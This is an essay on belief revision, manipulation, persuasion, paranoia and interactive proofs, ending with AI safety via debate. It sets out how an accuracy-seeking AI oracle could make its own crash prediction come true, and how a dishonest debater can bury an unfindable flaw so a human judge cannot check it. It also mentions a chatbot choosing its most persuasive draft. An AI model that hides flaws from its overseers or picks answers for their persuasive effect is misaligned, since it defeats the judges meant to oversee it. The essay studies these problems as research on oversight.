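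Vavova proposes the general rule that a person should revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. By this rule, Cohen probably should have been less confident. He thought the two universities were equally good at training philosophers, yet they produced opposite opinions, so at least one of them was leading its students to a false one. He could have kept his belief if he had known, for example, that Harvard's professors were so charismatic that their students adopted any view they held, while Oxford's were dull.

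A stricter rule would require people to revise any belief unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable. Vavova reports that White distrusted this rule because it leads to general scepticism, since nobody can prove that all her faculties work without relying on some of them. White thought the worry about a belief's origins really comes from disagreement, such as learning that equally able people at Harvard thought otherwise. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed an entire population, anyone who found out would not be reassured by the lack of dissent.

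Schoenfield argues in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that some of these worries disappear if the same evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion. Cohen and a Harvard graduate might weigh simplicity and explanatory power differently, and both be reasonable. Vavova accepts that this may reduce the problem, but points out that an influence can also make someone violate her own standards, as a pill does to anyone whose standards require evidence.

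Vavova's rule doesn't work for someone whose every belief rests on the one in question. Once she sets that belief aside, she has nothing left with which to judge whether she is likely to be wrong. The same difficulty affects Joyce's argument about morality. The ratio test also fails in such cases, because it requires a prior that doesn't depend on the belief in question.

### Why it is hard to remove an installed belief

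The woman with the Waterloo pill may know that her credence should be 0.2 and still be unable to adopt that credence. Vavova notes that nobody can correct for an influence without knowing how it worked. In one of her examples, Oxford and Harvard hire two chefs, one of whom secretly sprinkles the food with a drug that can cause false beliefs. A philosopher who learns this doesn't know whether he ate the drugged food or which of his beliefs it might have changed.

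An agent who learns exactly which belief a pill installed may still hold other conclusions she reached by using it. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that an employee is a thief, and then someone gives her a pill that makes her believe he is. Over the next month she notices four small things, such as a late return from lunch. An honest employee is just as likely to do these things as a thief, but because she already suspects him, she treats each as 1.5 times more likely if he is a thief. When she learns about the pill, she discards the installed belief and returns to her original odds of 1/4, but she still counts the four incidents as evidence. Her odds are now 1/4 × 1.5⁴, or about 1.27, which leaves her 56% sure that he is a thief. To get back to 20%, she would have to remember all four incidents and judge each one again.

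Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard found a similar effect in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975). Participants read 25 pairs of suicide notes and tried to pick the real note in each pair. The experimenters told some that they had got 24 right and others only 10, regardless of how they had done. They then admitted they had made up the scores. Participants who had heard the high score still rated their ability higher than those who had heard the low one did.

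One explanation is that people think of reasons for a result and still believe those reasons after learning that the result was false. Someone who hears that she did badly may decide that she is too cheerful to understand despair. When the experimenters admit that they made up her result, she still thinks she is too cheerful, so she still has a reason to believe she did badly. Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) tested this explanation in *Perseverance of Social Theories* by giving people two invented case histories, which suggested either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. Many participants continued to believe the theory after learning that both cases were fictitious, and the results suggested that coming up with explanations was part of the reason.

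Psychologists have since studied how information continues to affect people's reasoning after it has been corrected. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did this less if the correction came with another explanation for the fire, such as arson.

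On average, misinformation has only a small effect after it has been corrected. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that the remaining effect was equivalent to a correlation of 0.05, barely distinguishable from zero. Corrections worked less well if people had heard the misinformation repeatedly, if it came from a credible source, or if time had passed before the correction. These conditions are more typical of a belief someone has held for years than of a story she read ten minutes ago.

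Warnings help somewhat. In the suicide-note experiments, the effect largely disappeared among people who had done the task when the researchers also explained how false impressions can persist. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang (2010) found that giving people a detailed warning before they read a story containing misinformation reduced the misinformation's later influence but didn't eliminate it. The manager could also ask herself how she would have interpreted the late lunch if someone had installed the belief that the employee was honest. Charles Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) found that a similar exercise made people's judgements of evidence less biased, while asking them to be fair did not.

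### Beliefs chosen for the holder's good

A selector may install a false belief because it will help the person who holds it. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), by Dominic Johnson and James Fowler, shows how overestimating one's own strength could be useful. In their model, two rivals can each claim a resource, and they fight if both do. Each claims it only if it thinks it is stronger. Overconfidence can spread through a population, provided the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

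Suppose the resource is worth 10, a fight costs 2, and an animal has a 30% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 on average. An animal that judges its strength accurately would give up the resource, because it knows it is probably weaker. An overconfident animal would fight and do better on average.

The illusion helps only because the animal has a poor rule for deciding when to fight. An animal that worked out its expected payoff would fight whenever its chance of winning was above 20%, with no need for the illusion. The overconfident animal may also fight when its chance is only 10%, and lose 1 on average. Likewise, a person who talks herself into applying for a difficult job may benefit from the application, then lose more by resigning from her current job before she hears back.

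The ratio test applies in the same way when the selector is kind. A coach who tells every runner she can win would say so whether or not it was true, so the ratio is 1. A runner who works this out should go back to her own estimate, even if she ran faster when she believed the coach.

*Hyperstition as the Natural Enemy of Rationality* describes a society in which everyone believes that anyone who intentionally harms another person will suffer eternal punishment. If they all act on this belief, nobody hurts anyone. But an outsider can't adopt the belief just by seeing how pleasant such a society would be, because the benefits of a belief are no evidence that it is true. In the discussion below the essay, one reader objects that people who set up useful falsehoods for others have an incentive to choose ones that serve themselves. Another asks how someone who had adopted a false belief on purpose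 could tell whether it was working, since she presumably would no longer know it was false.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

The same essay begins with a box that will contain a diamond only if someone believes it does. Unlike the belief about eternal punishment, this one becomes true when someone holds it. The essay also imagines someone who becomes a millionaire if she believes she will. If she instead believes she will become a trillionaire, she ends up with a hundred billion dollars. The belief that she will become a trillionaire is less accurate, but it makes her much richer.

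Suppose a violinist has a 90% chance of passing an audition if she is confident and a 10% chance if she doubts herself. A teacher who convinces her that her chance is 90% makes that forecast correct, and so does a rival who convinces her that it is 10%. Neither needs to know anything about her playing. Over many auditions, both would have accurate forecasting records, and whoever reached her first would determine her chance of passing.

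The ratio test doesn't protect her from the rival. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to make her confident or doubtful. She will have been doubtful in 90% of the auditions she fails and 10% of those she passes. Doubt is nine times as likely to have been installed if she is going to fail as if she is going to pass, so when she applies the test to her doubt, she correctly expects to fail. The ratio is high because the doubt harms her playing, not because the selector knew anything.

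Finding out what the rival did may not help her either. As long as she doubts herself, the forecast of 10% is accurate, so she can't reject it as false. She would be better off believing the other forecast, which would then become accurate, but wanting to be confident may not make her so. To decide whose forecast to listen to, she needs to know which outcome each forecaster wants.

Few real beliefs have so strong an effect. *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Lee Jussim and Kent Harber, 2005) reviews 35 years of research on whether teachers' expectations change how well their pupils do, and finds that such effects occur but are usually small. If the effect is small and gradual, a selector may have only one accurate forecast available. Suppose the violinist's chance of passing rises steadily from 45% if she is certain of failure to 55% if she is certain of success. The only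 accurate forecast is then 50%, because any other would differ from her resulting chance of passing.

The effect can be much stronger when many people act on the same forecast. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Self-Confirming Predictions Can Be Arbitrarily Bad* (2019). An AI system that aims only at accuracy predicts the share price of a widely followed company, and investors trust the system's predictions. If it predicts a price of zero, they sell their shares, the company collapses, and the prediction is exactly right. An optimistic prediction would be more likely to miss, because a healthy company's share price fluctuates.

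A forecaster can therefore do harm without wanting to. Suppose that doubt cut the violinist's chance of passing to 1%, while confidence still gave her a 90% chance. Suppose also that her forecaster earned points for accuracy, measured by average squared error. A forecast of 90% would have an error of 0.09 and a forecast of 1% an error of about 0.01, so the forecaster would score better by giving the forecast that made her almost certainly fail.

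Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a remedy in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). The operators hide some of the system's answers from everyone, chosen at random, and score only the hidden ones. The system then gains nothing by influencing readers, because nobody reads the answers that are scored. But the system's forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it, so it may be wrong once somebody does.

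## An argument the listener cannot refute

A listener can check an argument step by step, which ought to make her safer than someone who learns that her belief came from a pill and has no reasoning to examine. But if the listener finds nothing wrong with the argument, either it is sound or the speaker knows more than she does and has hidden the flaw well.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes the problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrites ancient history, and found it so persuasive that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they persuaded him just as completely. So did the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

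He got out by reading other fringe historians. Their theories traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each seemed practically proven, yet they contradicted one another. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe what professors of archaeology believe. If someone now offers him a good argument that the Bronze Age was completely different, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He names this attitude after learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up after finding that nothing one does makes a difference.

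### What a convincing argument is worth

Alexander says that his refusal is the correct Bayesian response, because an argument's persuasiveness is no evidence if false arguments are as persuasive as true ones. To make this exact, suppose that true claims always find an argument that convinces the listener, and that false claims do so with frequency f. Then

P(true | convincing argument) = prior / (prior + (1 − prior) × f)

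With a prior of 0.1, this gives:

| How often a false claim finds a convincing argument (f) | Her credence after being convinced |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.10 |

The value of f depends on the subject, the listener and the speaker. A bookkeeper may catch nearly every false argument about a set of accounts but hardly any about Bronze Age pottery.

A skilled persuader raises f. Suppose each argument for a false claim has a 5% chance of convincing the listener. An amateur uses the first argument he thinks of, so f is 5%. A professional who has tested his arguments on people like her can pick one that will work, if he has one. With 14 independent arguments, f is 51%, and with 60 it is 95%. The chatbot that drafted a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect raised f in the same way.

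Reading incompatible theories lets a listener estimate f without knowing which theory is right. If she reads four and all of them convince her, at least three false claims have convinced her, since at most one of the theories can be true. If she had thought every value of f from 0 to 100% equally likely, she should now expect it to be at least 80%. A convincing argument for the next such theory should then raise her credence in it only from, say, 10% to about 12%. This assumes that she didn't pick the four theories for their persuasiveness. If she read only the most gifted fringe writers, her estimate applies to them, and f may be lower for everyone else.

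It is also generous to assume that every true claim comes with a convincing argument. If professors are dull writers, so that arguments for true claims convince her half the time and arguments for false ones 80% of the time, then finding an argument convincing should lower her credence in the claim from 10% to about 6.5%.

Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He thinks the average uneducated person should trust theirs much less, because politicians, swindlers and charming partners could talk such a person into anything. For such people, rejecting every belief that sounds weird is a sensible defence, though it can also lead them to reject true beliefs, since he points out that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird in some circles.

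By Alexander's own reasoning, the listener should completely refuse to update only when f is 100%. When f is 50%, her credence should nearly double. Even at 100%, she should keep her prior under the formula, whereas Alexander says he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the speaker is right.

### Rejecting an argument without finding the flaw

The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that a runner can never finish a race, because he must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. For centuries, people who couldn't say what was wrong with this argument still knew that runners finish races.

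In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends this kind of closed-mindedness for controversial beliefs too. He argues that a person can know that an argument is misleading even if every step seems compelling and she can't find the mistake. Then she shouldn't be willing to lower her confidence in response to the argument, so she shouldn't approach it with an open mind.

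Fantl adds that a lack of expertise can help someone keep her knowledge, and the formula shows why this can be true. Suppose an expert would miss the flaw in a bad argument 5% of the time, and an amateur 90% of the time. Both start with a credence of 0.1 in the conclusion, and neither finds a flaw. The expert's credence should rise to 0.69 and the amateur's only to 0.11, because the amateur would probably have found nothing even if the argument had a flaw.

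He also thinks that people sometimes shouldn't engage with such arguments at all. A listener who has decided not to change her mind, but discusses the argument as though she might, can end up manipulating the speaker.

Fantl's defence applies to people who actually know that the conclusion is false. A devoted reader of Velikovsky would also claim to know that the archaeologists' conclusions are false, and would feel just as entitled to ignore them. A listener can't use the defence to work out which of these positions she is in. Relying on an estimate of f is more even-handed, because she would also have to discount convincing arguments for what she already believes.

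### The dogmatism paradox

Saul Kripke raised a puzzle in a lecture, later published by Gilbert Harman in *Thought* (1973), which suggests that knowledge would justify ignoring far more than clever arguments. Suppose a student knows that her exam is on Friday. Any evidence that it is on another day must be misleading, since it points to something false. She knows this, and it seems reasonable to disregard evidence one knows is misleading. So she can apparently disregard all evidence against a Friday exam, including a corrected timetable from the university.

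Harman replied that new evidence can make a person lose knowledge. Before she sees the corrected timetable, she knows that the exam is on Friday and that any evidence against this would be misleading. Once she sees it, she no longer knows that the exam is on Friday, so she no longer knows that the timetable is misleading.

Roy Sorensen explained in 1988 why she can no longer rely on her earlier knowledge. She knew that if evidence against Friday turned up, it would be misleading, but she knew this mainly because she didn't expect any to turn up. Sorensen called this junk knowledge because it is useless in the one situation where she would want to apply it.

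To put numbers on his point, suppose she is 99% sure that the exam is on Friday. There is a 90% chance that a friend will tell her it is on Thursday if it is, and a 1% chance that he will say so if it is on Friday. Beforehand, she can be 99.1% sure that he either won't say "Thursday" or will be wrong. But most of that probability comes from the 98.1% chance that he won't say it. If he does, her credence in Friday should fall to 52%.

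Maria Lasonen-Aarnio suggests in *The Dogmatism Puzzle* (2014) that the student might still know that the exam is on Friday and yet be unreasonable to ignore the timetable. People can't reliably distinguish knowing something from only seeming to know it, so a habit of ignoring contrary evidence would often lead them into error.

None of these replies shows that she should go looking for contrary evidence. Kripke was especially interested in someone who decides in advance to avoid such evidence, for fear of losing a true belief. By Good's theorem, a perfect Bayesian never expects free evidence to make her decisions worse, so she has no reason to avoid it, but a person who expects to misjudge the evidence does. Kripke admitted that he had read little in defence of astrology and had sometimes ignored a case for it that he couldn't refute.

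### Detecting a scheme without understanding it

A listener who deals with the same person repeatedly can also watch how that person behaves. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) designed a defence for an agent whose opponent can predict its reasoning, and tested it in computer simulations.

In one game, a sender receives one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If she accepts, they split the money as he proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. The receiver thinks there are two kinds of sender. A haggler starts near zero, raises his offer when she rejects it and lowers it when she accepts. A random sender picks every offer at random. She should reject a haggler's offers until they stop improving, but accept anything from a random sender, because rejecting his offers doesn't change the later ones.

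A schemer who can work through the receiver's reasoning pretends to be random. He opens with a fairly high offer, which a haggler would almost never make, and then offers very little. The opening offer rules out a haggler, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random, and the low offers that follow give her no evidence against this. There are 11 possible offers, so a random sender makes any particular sequence of 12 with probability (1/11)¹², and a tenth offered 12 times in a row is exactly as likely as any irregular sequence. The schemer kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected him to.

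She makes the mistake of comparing the explanations on her list only with each other, without checking whether any of them is good enough. Alon and colleagues' defence adds that check. In each round, she simulates 200 games with each kind of sender she knows. She compares how far a file-compression program can shrink the real and simulated offers, since a repetitive sequence shrinks more than a random one. She also compares her total earnings with her earnings in the simulated games. If no known kind of sender passes both tests, she concludes that she can't model her opponent and rejects every offer for the rest of the game.

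This costs her money too, but it works as a threat even if she doesn't understand what the schemer is doing, because a schemer who can predict her beliefs can also predict her retaliation.

With one choice of settings, the defence cut the ratio of the schemer's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. Against a schemer who would settle for a small share, the best settings doubled the receiver's average earnings from 0.1 to 0.2 per round. Against one who insisted on keeping at least half, most settings left the receiver with less than 0.1 because retaliation began early. The schemer also lost a good deal in that case.

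The schemers stayed dishonest. Alon and colleagues assume that a schemer knows exactly how the detector works. The less demanding schemer learned to vary his offers and keep her total just inside the permitted range for as long as that was profitable.

The defence also lowers the receiver's earnings when the sender really is random. She would average 0.5 per round by accepting everything from him, but even the most lenient detector reduced this to about 0.4. The chance that she would wrongly accuse him by the end of the game was just under 50% with the most lenient settings and almost 100% with the strictest. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism overly aggressive.

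An alarm is weaker evidence of scheming if it also goes off for honest senders, just as a convincing argument is weaker evidence for its conclusion if false claims can be argued convincingly too. Suppose one sender in ten is a schemer, and the alarm goes off for every schemer and for 40% of honest senders. When it goes off, the chance that the sender is a schemer is only 22%.

They also tried the defence in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance picks game A or game B, and in each of 12 rounds one player chooses a row while the other chooses a column. The row player may know which game it is, but the column player has to infer it from the rows he picks, because they learn the scores only at the end. The table shows what the row player wins from the column player:

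| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game A, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game B, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game B, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In game A, a naive row player picks the top row, which has the higher average payoff. The column player infers that it is game A, picks the middle column and loses nothing. A scheming row player opens with the bottom row instead, so the column player infers game B, picks the left column and loses 4. But a column player who thinks one step further than the schemer recognises the bluff and picks the right column, so the schemer loses 2 every time he plays the bottom row. He can't model a player like her, so he attributes her choice to chance.

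A schemer with the detector notices that someone he had fooled wouldn't keep picking the right column. He switches to the row with the better worst case, which protects him from a cleverer deceiver. In game A, that is the top row, the one an honest player would have picked. Her best reply is the middle column, and both of them score 0.

### How suspicion turns into paranoia

The receiver could instead learn to think one step further than the schemer. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulated this in the same money-splitting game. The extra step helped against a real schemer, because the receiver saw through his act and pressed him for better offers.

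The receiver's greater sophistication hurt her when the sender was simple. She suspected that a truly random sender might be scheming, so she needed about five rounds to recognise him, compared with two for the less sophisticated receiver.

She did worst against an ordinary haggler. She expected the sender to be either random or a schemer who would open with a fairly high offer to look random. When the haggler opened near zero, she ruled out a schemer, decided that he was random, and accepted his low offers. A haggler improves his offer only after a rejection, and she never rejected one, so she never saw the evidence that he wasn't random.

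This trap depends on the model's assumption that each player considers only the random sender and opponents exactly one level below her. A receiver who also considered the haggler would have recognised him from his first offer. Alon and colleagues suggest in their later work on the detector that players should consider every level below their own.

They compare the sophisticated receiver to a woman who waves at a friend in the street and gets no wave back. The friend probably didn't see her. She could also conclude that he saw her and chose to ignore her, or that he followed her there to upset her by pretending not to see her. In each interpretation, he has thought about her more than in the one before.

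Alon and colleagues propose this as a possible mechanism for paranoia. Paranoia would then come from applying too much strategic reasoning to innocent behaviour rather than from understanding other minds too little. They have shown this only in simulated agents, and the receiver also had to see the behaviour as intentional to become suspicious. When every player's choices were very noisy, the sophisticated receiver took a random sender for a harmless one who made mistakes.

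An oversensitive detector can also cause the same condition, because a person who has one will keep finding deception even without an elaborate theory of what others are thinking.

### Blinding, purging and becoming unpredictable

In *Paranoia* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argues that behaviour that looks insane from outside is often a reasonable response to competent adversaries.

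Habryka starts with the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars. Suppose half the cars are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are "lemons" worth $4,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average, $7,000. If the owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they withdraw, and only lemons are left. An honest inspection for $200 would solve the problem, but the dealer may own the inspection company and the agency that certifies inspectors. He asks what to do when adversaries predict whichever method of checking someone will use and corrupt that too.

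He thinks nobody has a good general answer, and describes three things people do in practice.

People who cut off a source because someone may have corrupted it can lose good information along with the bad. American courts, for example, keep much of the relevant evidence from juries in case lawyers use it to mislead them. By his own account, the CIA analyst Samuel Adams found evidence in the 1960s that the United States faced about 600,000 opponents in Vietnam, when it had assumed about 250,000. A senior colleague told him that the agency's research staff couldn't use even a reduced figure of 500,000 because it wasn't official, and the agency eventually accepted the military's figure of 299,000.

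Another response is to purge the people who might be deceiving you. This can work in an organisation where lying is common, but skilled deceivers are hard to identify. In 1953, the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg as Soviet spies, though many people at the time thought they were innocent or that the sentence was too harsh. Soviet messages that the government released in 1995 showed that Julius had belonged to a spy ring. Loyalty investigations in the same period harmed many innocent people. Habryka warns that a purge can leave only the most competent schemers in place, and that searching for traitors makes everyone more suspicious, which leads to further purges.

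The remaining option is to become unpredictable, since a manipulator needs to know how his target will react. Habryka's example is Richard Nixon's plan to let the North Vietnamese believe he was angry enough to do anything, including use nuclear weapons. But allies and employees find an unpredictable person just as hard to deal with as enemies do.

A commenter objects that Nixon was making a threat, not protecting himself from false information. The commenter also thinks paranoia is usually selective, so that a person doubts everything from one source but readily believes anyone else who distrusts it. Habryka replies that this sounds more like political tribalism, and that the worst paranoia begins when someone close breaks a long-standing trust.

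### What refusal costs

A policy of ignoring convincing arguments blocks true beliefs along with false ones. Suppose a listener hears arguments for 100 unfamiliar claims, of which ten are true, and f is 50%. She finds the arguments for all ten true claims and 45 of the 90 false ones convincing. If she ignores all 55 arguments, she avoids 45 false beliefs but misses ten true ones.

Whether it is wise to ignore such arguments depends on how much is lost if they are right. In 1847, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that deaths from childbed fever at his hospital in Vienna fell sharply once doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution. Many of his colleagues rejected the idea for years, and women went on dying. Alexander praises doctors for ignoring exciting new studies until further studies and reviews have confirmed them, because so many turn out to be wrong. That is sensible when waiting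 does little harm, but handwashing was easy and might save many lives.

This suggests that the listener should act on a convincing argument whenever the stakes are high enough. In the example above, acting on all 55 claims would benefit her if each true one gained her more than 4.5 times what each false one lost her. But a manipulator can exploit that rule by inventing the stakes. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for a few dollars and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning or met anyone who lives by it.

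Refusing to be persuaded has sometimes protected people when almost every expert was wrong. A law student commenting on Alexander's essay cites *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. The arguments for eugenics convinced some of the most brilliant judges in the country. Only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student considers Butler wrong about nearly everything else and suspects he may just have been lucky.

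Alexander also sees a danger in never learning to refuse a convincing argument. He cites research that found terrorists to be disproportionately well off and educated, many of them engineers. He speculates that they hadn't lost enough arguments to learn to distrust convincing ones. He is still glad that some people keep taking such arguments seriously, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false.

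A manipulator can also exploit a listener's refusal to be persuaded. Suppose a woman belongs to a religious group whose leader is stealing from it. Her credence that he is a thief is 0.1, and a friend outside the group shows her a strong case against him. If f, the chance that a false accusation would look this convincing, is 5%, her credence should rise to 0.69. But the leader has warned her for years that outsiders can make anything sound convincing, so she sets f at 100% and stays at 0.1. The warning works without the leader having to answer the accusation or know in advance what it would be.

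Her refusal would have protected her if she had applied it to his arguments too, but she doubts every argument from outside and none of his. This is the selective distrust that Habryka's critic describes. She would do better to estimate f herself, from past arguments that convinced her and that she could later check, than to accept an estimate from someone who benefits from it. A high f is also no reason to refuse arguments she can easily check herself, such as one based on a bank statement that shows where the money went.

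A manipulator doesn't need her trust to do this. He can publish convincing nonsense on every side of a question until f really is close to 100%, and she will then be right to ignore all the arguments, including the true ones. This helps anyone who benefits from her current opinion, as tobacco companies benefited when smokers had not yet decided that smoking was dangerous.

Suspicion gives the speaker even more control if it makes a listener treat his support for a claim as evidence against it, because he can then make her doubt a true claim by arguing for it. If she instead keeps her prior when he speaks, he gains nothing by speaking.

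## A weak checker and a strong prover

A listener who can't tell good arguments from bad has to estimate f, how often a false claim would convince her, and a manipulator can interfere with her estimate. For some claims she can set f herself, by choosing a test that a false claim would almost certainly fail. If the claim passes, she can accept it from someone far cleverer than she is without having to trust him.

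Suppose a dealer offers a colour-blind woman two balls and says that one is red and the other green. They look identical to her. She holds one in each hand and lets him look, then puts them behind her back and secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she swaps the balls. She shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can see the answer. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, with a half chance of being right. The probability of a cheat answering correctly in 20 rounds is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

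If her prior was 0.1 and he answers correctly 20 times, her credence should rise above 0.99999. She doesn't need to know what he wants or how he chose his claim. His intelligence doesn't matter either, because reasoning can't help him guess a coin toss.

She has to keep the coin secret, since a dealer who could see it in a mirror behind her would pass every time. The test also shows only that he can tell the balls apart. If both balls were red and one had a scratch that she had missed, he would pass honestly and she would wrongly conclude that their colours differed.

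### Interactive proofs

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a general theory of such tests in 1985. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a checker who has limited time but can toss coins. The procedure must have two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the checker.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince her, whatever he does, except with some small probability.

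The ball test is complete because an honest dealer always passes. It is sound because a cheat has only a 50% chance of passing each round, and the checker can make his overall chance as small as she likes by adding rounds. Soundness holds against every possible prover, so unlike the judge who faced the prosecutor, the checker doesn't have to work out the sender's selection rule.

The prover can prove some claims without a conversation. If he says that a huge number isn't prime, he can give the checker two factors and she can multiply them. But if he says that the first player can force a win from some position in a long board game, a written proof might have to list an answer to every possible reply, then to every reply after that, and she could never read it all.

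In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a conversation can settle such questions. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that two classes of problems are the same. IP contains those whose answers a checker can verify through an interactive proof in a reasonable time. PSPACE contains those that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. "Reasonable" here means growing no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question. A checker can therefore verify the result of a computation that might take longer than the age of the universe.

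### How one lie forces another

Shamir built on a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had found for checking a count. Suppose the checker wants to know how many combinations of x and y make "x or y" true, where each variable is 1 (true) or 0 (false). The answer is 3. She could count these herself, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ combinations to check.

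The expression x + y − xy equals 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false, so the count is the sum of this expression over all four combinations. They proceed as follows:

1. The prover claims that the total is 3. He also gives a formula for the sum over y alone, with x left open: x + 1.
2. She checks that this agrees with his total. It gives 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, which makes 3.
3. She picks a random value for x from a large range, say 5. His formula gives 6, so he is now committed to the claim that the sum over y is 6 when x is 5.
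4. When x is 5, the expression becomes 5 − 4y. She adds its values for y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 5 + 1 = 6, as he claimed.

A prover who falsely claims a total of 4 needs a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. But the true formula is x + 1, and two different straight lines cross at most once. If the checker picks x at random from a million numbers, she has at most one chance in a million of picking the point where the formulas agree. If she picks 5, his formula gives 11 instead of 6, so he now has to defend a false claim about a sum with fewer terms.

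With 100 variables, a lying prover would have to keep replacing one false claim with another for about 100 rounds, until the claim was simple enough for the checker to test. More complicated expressions give curves that can cross several times, so the checker picks her random numbers from a larger range. Shamir extended the method to questions about whether a player in a game has a good move for every reply.

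This protection only works if the question is exact enough to turn into arithmetic, and even an honest prover may need an astronomical amount of computing power to answer the checker.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for questions that people have to judge in ordinary language. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. One system's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Developers would train the systems by having them play this game repeatedly.

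In one example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday, with Alice arguing for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess this last point, rather than every argument for and against both places.

The debate about a count shows how this saves work. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499, and the judge asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice had given the right total and answered honestly, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

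Irving and colleagues prove that, with optimal play, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE before a judge limited to polynomial time. A judge who could only check a single system's answer, without an opponent or follow-up questions, would be limited to problems with short written proofs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for problems in PSPACE, the number of bits of the debate the judge must read grows only as the logarithm of the question's length.

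The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies her rule without error. Irving and colleagues call the mathematics an analogy. They say that whether debate works with people depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can show. In their small trial, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to choose the pixels. However, unlike people arguing in words, who can lie about almost anything, the debaters couldn't lie about what a pixel looked like.

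### A flaw that neither debater can find

Bob could catch Alice because he knew which half of her count was wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe testing debate with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a practical amount of time. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors in two and says that neither half contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one half but not which, so he has to guess, both here and at every later split. His chance of guessing right 20 times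 in a row is about one in a million, and this range takes around a thousand splits to narrow down to a single number. If he ever guesses wrong, he may challenge a true statement.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject this particular argument, because Bob can explain that factors are hard to find. In the physics debates, they found no similar sign that a judge could use. Their method for a dishonest debater is to assume a relevant claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, then do the same with many more claims. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is about one in a thousand. He can be almost certain that his argument contains a false claim without knowing which one it is, so even an opponent who knows everything he knows couldn't find it.

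An honest argument can look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one. Suppose two arguments each have 1,000 essential steps, and one contains a single false step. If she checks ten steps of the flawed argument at random, she has only a 1% chance of finding the false one. The honest debater says that the flawed argument must have a false step somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the sound one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find any flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it has many flaws.

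### Estimating instead of finding

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of true and false parts is. Alice then picks a part and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that part until a human can judge what is left. Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong.

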